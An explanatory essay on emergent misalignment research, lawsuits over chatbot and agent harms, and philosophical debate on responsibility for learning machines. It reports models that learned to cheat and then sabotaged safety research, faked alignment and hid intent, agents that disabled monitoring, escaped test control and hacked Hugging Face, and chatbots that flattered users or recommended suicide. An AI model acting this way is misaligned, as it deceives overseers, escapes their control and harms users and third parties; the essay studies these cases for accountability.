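
Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful programmer leaves a security hole in 5 percent of answers and a malicious programmer does so in 80 percent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 16. If the odds start at a million to one against that character, five insecure answers make them about even. But when a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters supply it, so each answer multiplies the odds by a number close to 1 and barely changes them.

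Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, and it works far more slowly. Even after 6,000 examples, most of GPT-4o's answers were harmless. One reason may be that the examples could also have come from a programmer who was merely careless.

OpenAI researchers found direct evidence for this account inside GPT-4o (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misbehaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable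 characters.

When the researchers strengthened this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, and some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 produced harmful answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. Features picked at random from those that shifted most in training had almost no effect. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers blocked the responsible features during training, which reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent and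 performance on the task itself by about 4 percent.

A result from Vetter and colleagues fits the account less well. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination, and trained models on those pages. The human-written text did not reliably make the models misbehave, but questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The form or phrasing of the data must therefore matter as well as its villainous subject.

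### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil character is misleading. For 822 prompts from real users, they compared the original model's internal activity on each prompt with its activity on the harmful training data. The closer the two were, the more harmful the model's answer was after training. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Training data written as advice also caused about twice as much misbehaviour as the same content written as code.

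They report that models merely instructed to be evil showed no such pattern, and they take this as evidence against the character account, but the finding holds only on average. Correlations across the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and one model, Olmo, had nearly the same correlation whether it was told to be evil or trained on insecure code.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a single evil character. Olmo gave harmful answers 4.5 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice. The rate fell to 1.3 percent when the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity that went with this misbehaviour, but rose to 15.3 percent when they instead removed the pattern they had found in a copy trained on insecure code. So no single internal pattern controls malice in every case. Wang and colleagues had also found that different kinds of bad data activated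 different mixtures of features, several of them connected with sarcasm. The explanations are compatible if a model can take on many unpleasant characters, and the training data determine which one appears and on what prompts.

Other researchers suspect the training method. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* points to a common technique that saves money by training only a small set of numbers added to the model. Misalignment peaked when that set was medium-sized. This could mean that changing a tightly constrained model's personality is easier than teaching it a new skill.

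Some of the published findings may also result from how misalignment was measured. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Enough teams have reproduced the effect that its existence isn't in serious doubt, but its size is uncertain.

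### From cheating on tests to sabotage

As one of the *Nature* referees complained, no company would deliberately train a product on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. But developers do sometimes reward cheating by accident, and Anthropic studied this more realistic route in November 2025. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, 21 researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations taught a pretrained model to cheat on programming exercises. The Decoder reports that they first gave it hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks, which came from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

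The model learned to cheat routinely, as the researchers had expected. When it did, its scores rose sharply on all their tests of other misbehaviour. It sabotaged safety research, framed colleagues, cooperated with hackers and pretended to share its developers' values. In one test it turned down a hacking group's offer, but its written reasoning showed concern about getting caught. According to the IBTimes UK headline, the model hid dangerous intent 70 percent of the time, but that figure is for a research model under test, not Claude in ordinary use. The researchers had never trained it to deceive anyone, and said that this behaviour arose "solely as an unintended consequence" of learning to cheat.

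Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's headline. Telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but mostly stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this spread fell by 75 to 90 percent.

Both results make sense if training strengthens whichever character best fits the data. A model behaves like a dishonest character if it cheats despite a ban, but not if it has permission. Similarly, training on insecure code didn't cause wider misbehaviour when a teacher had asked for the code. Researchers call giving this kind of permission during training inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and a second team had introduced it a month earlier, in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

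In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment outside Anthropic. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, but those with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from permission, so the remedy may not work on every model.

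The researchers also tried presenting cheating as useful before the same training began. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests, then gave it no permission to cheat during the later training. After reading the documents, the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how later training will change it.

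Giving a model permission to misbehave during training can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models inoculated this way can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data. Adding harmless data sometimes makes this worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating that all came with permission. It gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time when the prompt included that permission, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the data were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the permission prompt rose to 16 percent. This is probably because the permission now distinguished the cheating examples from the clean ones, so the model could connect it with misbehaviour.

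### What "nobody chose it" is worth

Betley and colleagues, who reported the broad misbehaviour in early 2025, had expected their model to learn only the narrow task. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre (*“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*) that he would not have expected an advanced model to suggest murder after training on bad code. One *Nature* referee called the result "very surprising".

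Another referee disagreed, arguing that it was no surprise that narrow training could undo refusals everywhere, because researchers had shown in 2024 that a single pattern of internal activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. But this doesn't explain why the model still refused to give a napalm recipe but recommended murder to someone who had only asked for advice. Before the experiment, a well-informed developer could have predicted that bad training data would weaken a model's safety training, but it would have been much harder to predict malicious answers to harmless questions.

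Only the spread to other subjects was unintended, since somebody had chosen to train the model on insecure code. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that emergent misalignment "rarely occurs completely 'by accident'", because training on secure code and other harmless data practically never causes it. A person who deliberately trains a model for hacking might cause other misbehaviour without meaning to.

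Röttger was discussing people who deliberately train an existing model on bad examples. His point is weaker when developers teach the bad lesson by accident, as with the faulty tasks in OpenAI's training. However, Anthropic's researchers gave their model hints about how to cheat, so their study doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

Science Media Centre also quotes Simon McCallum, another computer scientist at Victoria University, who says this is mostly not happening to public models. He makes an exception for Grok, whose "MechaHitler" posts he attributes to Elon Musk's attempts to retrain it. One of the *Nature* referees raised the same possibility. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because xAI traced the posts to the system prompt. Earlier training may have made Grok more susceptible to those instructions, but nobody has shown that it did.

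Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to be helpful but without the usual safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. They think this was probably an unintended effect of training it to answer every request. Further training on harmless human-written data made the problem worse. In a separate experiment, they trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

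Ordinary mistakes in training data are less likely to cause the full effect. In the same study, broad misbehaviour appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. Removing bad examples does not guarantee that a model will behave well. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator.

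Developers now know of the general danger, but nobody can reliably predict which data will cause it. Li and colleagues can predict which prompts will bring out the worst answers once they know that the data are harmful, which is an easier problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a score calculated before training failed to rank datasets by how much harm they would cause. The two worst datasets scored no higher than the harmless one about teaching. The system in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) did better than chance and caught harmful examples that OpenAI's filter had missed. But when its developers used it to edit real post-training data, it wasn't clear that the resulting models behaved any better.

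Results on prevention are also mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more favourable writing about AI were still vulnerable to broad misbehaviour after narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted, based on one Qwen model, that early stopping would be enough. Early stopping may also be hardest to use when it is most needed, because misbehaviour spreads further from tasks that a model has learned well, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

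Poor forecasts matter less if developers can detect the problem before release, and the evidence that they can is more encouraging. In OpenAI's experiments, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual tests showed no problem. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the malicious answers from a misaligned GPT-4o, though the finding about response lengths is a reason to check that the misalignment is really gone.

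A developer that discovers cheating in its training and doesn't test for wider misbehaviour can no longer claim to be surprised by it, and may well be negligent. OpenAI's research model had been trained in a way that rewarded unauthorised shortcuts, and Anthropic's study had been public for more than seven months when the model's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that emergent misalignment contributed to the break-in, but by then it was a known possibility that developers could test for.

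## How the law decides: lawsuits over chatbot and agent harms

A developer can lose a lawsuit over what its model did even if it did not foresee that behaviour. A driver whose brakes fail can sue the carmaker without proving that anyone there wanted them to fail, and most lawsuits over AI harms follow similar rules. The court looks mainly at how safe the product was, how careful the company was and what it told the public. Plaintiffs still allege deliberate choices at length, because a few claims require them and juries can award extra damages for them.

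None of the main US cases over deaths, delusions or hacking had reached a verdict by early December 2026. The plaintiffs' allegations about developers' choices therefore remain unproven, and the few rulings so far mostly concern which claims may go ahead and in which court.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined them in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*.

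A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. A product has a design defect if the maker built it as intended, but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. An example is a ladder model that tips over because its base is too narrow. Failure to warn covers foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced.

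Under these definitions, calling something a bug helps a defendant less than one might expect. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on retired instructions that had come back by accident. If a court treated Grok as a product and accepted this account, the posts would look like the result of a manufacturing defect, and xAI couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful. If the instructions belonged to the design, a plaintiff could call the design defective. (Courts may hesitate to apply the first category to software, since a coding error usually affects every copy.)

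Plaintiffs also bring claims that don't depend on a defect. One is negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable company would. Another is violation of consumer protection laws, which ban deceptive practices such as calling a product safe when it isn't. The table gives the usual rules, which vary from state to state.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What the developer must have known |
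|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its design | Nothing |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk | Nothing, but the risk usually has to be foreseeable |
| Failure to warn | Users got no adequate warning | The risk, unless experts at the time could have discovered it |
| Negligence | The company took too little care | Enough for a reasonable company to see the risk |
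| Deceptive practice | Statements were likely to mislead consumers | Often nothing, though some penalties require wilfulness |
| Fraud | A false statement led someone to rely on it | That the statement was false, or might well be |
| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud | Usually the danger, which the company consciously disregarded |

Courts generally treat a harm as foreseeable if the company should have expected that general kind of harm, even if the exact sequence of events was a surprise. It may be enough that OpenAI should have expected that agents with hacking skills, in a test environment with known leaks, might break into somebody's computers. The company would not need to have predicted that they would pick Hugging Face or do it to learn how a test was scored, which nobody could have done. What counts as foreseeable also changes as research is published.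 A developer whose model turned malicious after training on insecure code in 2024 would have had a good defence, but that defence would be weak today.

### The design test applied to one feature

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). His lawyers might argue that the defect is ChatGPT's tendency to answer medical questions when its confidence is low.

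California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents use this test against ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The pastor could argue that people expect confident medical advice to be sound, and OpenAI could reply that it tells users ChatGPT makes mistakes.

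The other way is to weigh risks against benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost.

One candidate for the safer design is the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. Per hundred questions, the check cost GPT-5 about 7 right answers and spared it about 30 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a right one does good, the check is worth having when

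30 × h > 7

or when h is above roughly 0.23. For advice about a possible blood clot, h is surely much higher than that. The check also doubles the computing needed for each answer, which is a real cost but a small one next to an embolism.

OpenAI would have good replies. The figures come from obscure general-knowledge questions, so the pastor's lawyers would need a similar test on medical ones. They would also have to show that the check would have changed the advice he got. If ChatGPT would have told him twice that his symptoms could wait, the check would have made no difference. But the jury would not have to decide whether OpenAI intended ChatGPT to present guesses as facts.

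### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, and the first important ruling on that point came in a case against another company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) lists the design choices she objects to. The characters stuttered, showed the three dots of someone typing, and often insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over.

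Garcia also alleges that the danger was foreseeable. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text.

The defendants replied that Character.AI isn't a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued that strict liability covers only tangible goods. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost the whole case proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lies in its design, not in ideas or expressions within it. The claims against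 Google also survived, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component, according to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*.

Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which came closest to accusing the company of deliberate cruelty. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she did so because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

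Conway's ruling didn't establish what Character Technologies had actually done, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, although Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places it in a wider trend of judging software by its functions and design, which began with social media. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the app was defective.

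### The families' cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* lists seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are an unfair competition claim, a wrongful death claim and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. His parents say ChatGPT worked exactly as designed, but they could win on most of these claims without proving that OpenAI intended harm.

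OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In February 2026 a California judge put Raine, Allan Brooks's suit and ten other cases under joint management as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Several of the plaintiffs are alive, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve as wrongful death suits. Five of the eight cases in the motion for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge paused the cases until they had a trial judge and did not rule on the merits. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over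 Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the company's legal responsibility as an open question.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the mother's estate was suing in state court. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" on when federal courts should defer to state courts.

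More families sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, accuses OpenAI of a "deliberate and voluntary decision to release a dangerous and defective product". One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that ChatGPT manipulated them for months and left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering.

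The word "deliberate" adds little to that accusation, because every release is deliberate. The dispute is over what OpenAI knew about the product it released. But the same lawyers also accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, and the second accusation does depend on intention. Intention will be hard to prove, because probably nobody at OpenAI knew that Mathias Habib existed. The lawyers would have to persuade a court that a company can deliberately encourage a suicide through a product that behaves in ways its staff never see.

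### Florida, eight more states and the Meta settlement

State governments can sue under consumer protection law over what a company told the public, often without having to prove that the product injured any particular person.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Puresource News counts ten claims against OpenAI and Altman: four of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If Florida can prove this, it will meet even the demanding standard for fraud.

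So far the courts have decided only where to hear the case. The defendants moved it to federal court in July, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and wants it to stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Those last requests concern design, and a court could grant them without deciding why OpenAI made ChatGPT that way.

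On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI through the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) find in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company deceptively called harmful products safe. The states cite the products' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents.

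OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that states should write rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict self-improving models until developers can show that the models share human values. No court has ruled on any of the eight suits.

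The states had just used a similar approach against Meta. In litigation that began in 2023, forty-two attorneys general accused the company of designing its social networks to keep children hooked while assuring the public that they were safe. Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, for $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

The settlement shows that a very large company would rather pay than let juries decide whether it had designed for compulsive use, but it creates no precedent and proves nothing about OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix suspect that it made the states more eager to sue. The comparison is also imperfect because engineers wrote the code for endless scrolling, which makes its purpose fairly easy to establish, while ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 resulted from a mixture of rewards and went against the company's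 written rules. The states would need evidence about how OpenAI chose those rewards to prove that it designed ChatGPT to flatter, but they could prove deception just by showing that the company's assurances were misleading.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit of November 16, 2026 relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The suit involves no defective product in the usual sense, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone and Hugging Face was not using them.

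California says the attack resulted from several choices by OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting and that it ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

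OpenAI has said that it left out filters to measure how well its models could hack, so the omission was deliberate. Whether it was unfair or unreasonable depends more on the missing monitors and the earlier alarms. The company says it has been open about the incident, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. It objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That is a fair point about the industry but a weak defence, because a common danger is easier to foresee. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

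California also alleges deception. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The court orders that California seeks could matter more than either sum. No court has yet ruled on the suit.

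### Causation and what users do

Even a badly designed chatbot may not have caused the harm. People had delusions and took their own lives before chatbots existed, and distress may lead someone to use ChatGPT more.

Statistics about chatbots may not be enough to prove an individual case. A civil plaintiff has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100,000 people have a breakdown while using a neutral chatbot and 3 in 100,000 while using a flattering one. The ratio R between these rates is 1.5, and the share of breakdowns among the second group that flattery explains is

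(R − 1) / R = 0.5 / 1.5

or one in three. The share is above half only if R is greater than 2. On these numbers flattery would injure many people across a large population, yet none of them could win on the statistics alone. Chat logs can fill some of the gap, because they record what the chatbot told this person and what the person did next. The states' deception claims largely avoid the problem.

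OpenAI also points to what users did. Three lawsuits allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

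This defence is stronger when a chatbot gives facts that anyone could find in a library than when it encourages a plan. Product law also expects makers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore an age limit. In California, a user's own fault usually reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

### Free speech and false statements

OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in the Florida State cases. One widow replies that free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In Garcia's case, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", as *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports, but she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive that output. Futurism quotes her as saying that the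 defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check or typing dots, but harder to apply to training, because almost everything a developer trains into a chatbot is expressed in words. A reward that makes a model agree with everyone looks like design, since it applies whatever the subject. A single false sentence looks more like expression, and anyone it harms may have to sue for defamation instead.

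Mark Walters, a radio host, tried this after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's doubts. The court also noted that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. A plaintiff today could offer such evidence, for example the consistency check or the wide differences in hallucination rates between leading models.

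In September 2025, Germany's Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter view and issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. German law allows such an order without proof that the company was at fault, so it made no difference that nobody at xAI had written the post.

### Europe's new product liability rules

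The European Union is about to settle by legislation whether AI software counts as a product, a question American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. An older system may also come under the new rules if a developer substantially modifies it.

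A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after its release. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Only individuals can claim it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

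The directive also addresses the difficulty that outsiders have in finding out how a model came to behave as it did. If claimants make a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In the flattery cases, that might include the weights of the rewards and the results of tests before release. A court must presume that the product was defective if

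- the developer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence. It can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might have covered emergent misalignment in 2024, but it would fail for confident wrong answers.

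Confident wrong answers may also fall outside the directive because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information of the same kind. The claimant could answer that the chatbot, unlike a newspaper that printed one mistake, is a system that generates mistakes, and that the defect lies in how the developer built it. The directive doesn't settle this question.

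### Whether liability discourages testing

A company that studies the dangers of its own products creates evidence for the people who sue it. California cites OpenAI's report that agents had disabled their monitoring and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to test less or record less.

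The strength of this incentive to avoid testing depends on the claim. Avoiding tests gives little protection against a claim of defective design, because the plaintiff doesn't need to prove what the company knew. Not testing can make a negligence claim easier to win, since a reasonable company would have tested. Ignorance helps a company most against fraud claims and punitive damages, which depend on what it actually knew. Publishing some findings and withholding others is also risky. California's deception claim rests partly on the difference between 27 incidents and 80.

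In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, and it has never covered tests the company ran before the accident. Lawmakers could protect those tests too, but plaintiffs would then lose some of the best evidence that a developer knew of a danger before releasing the model.

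## How much responsibility the developers bear

A court can make a company pay for harm without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Blame is harder to justify, because it implies that somebody should have acted differently. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about who deserves blame for what a learning machine does, and their answers range from nobody to everyone involved.

### The responsibility gap

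Andreas Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with ordinary machines. Owners who follow the manual know what the machine will do, so they are in control and take responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is to blame, but if it explodes, the maker is to blame because candles aren't supposed to explode.

Machines that learn don't fit the rule that responsibility requires knowledge and control. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting through no fault of his own. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so errors are a feature of the system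 and "not merely a product flaw". Under that rule, nobody is responsible. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

His argument fits emergent misalignment best. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, they had no reason to expect that it would suggest poisoning a user's husband. But after they published the result, it was much harder for anyone else to claim surprise.

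The argument fits ordinary chatbots less well. Matthias's lifts keep learning after they are sold, whereas a chatbot's developer normally finishes training a version before releasing it. OpenAI could test the flattering version of GPT-4o before any of its 500 million users had access to it. Memory and new prompts can still change how a finished model behaves, but the developer can test for those effects too.

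Matthias also writes that knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help to assign responsibility. That is reasonable when deciding who should answer for one executive's delay, but a decision to release a product depends on how often it fails. OpenAI knew that o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong, even though it couldn't know which birthday the model would invent next.

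Another of Matthias's examples supports holding developers responsible. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist. Its makers can't eliminate errors, so they set it to raise false alarms more often than it misses a cancer, because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias thinks the programmer did his best and isn't to blame, as long as the program's limits are clear beforehand. Chatbot developers also choose between two kinds of error, a confident falsehood and an unnecessary "I don't know". By Matthias's standard, they have a good excuse only if they favour the less harmful kind and tell users about the chatbot's limits. Developers whose chatbot guesses at drug doses haven't favoured the less harmful kind.

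### Blame for the release

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without disclosing the danger. He treats this as a separate point, but his critics have emphasised it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a car company's manager can be to blame for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

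Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, conclude that a developer can't separate a model's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, and so must be responsible for all of them or for none. Their reasoning is that training starts from random numbers, presents the data in random order and produces one of a vast number of possible models, which then receives inputs that nobody anticipated. One way to avoid this all-or-nothing choice is to hold developers responsible for letting the outputs reach the public. A reckless release would then be wrong even if, by luck, nobody got hurt. They also discuss what they call the Flipside Argument, that developers who profit from a model's successes should answer for its failures.

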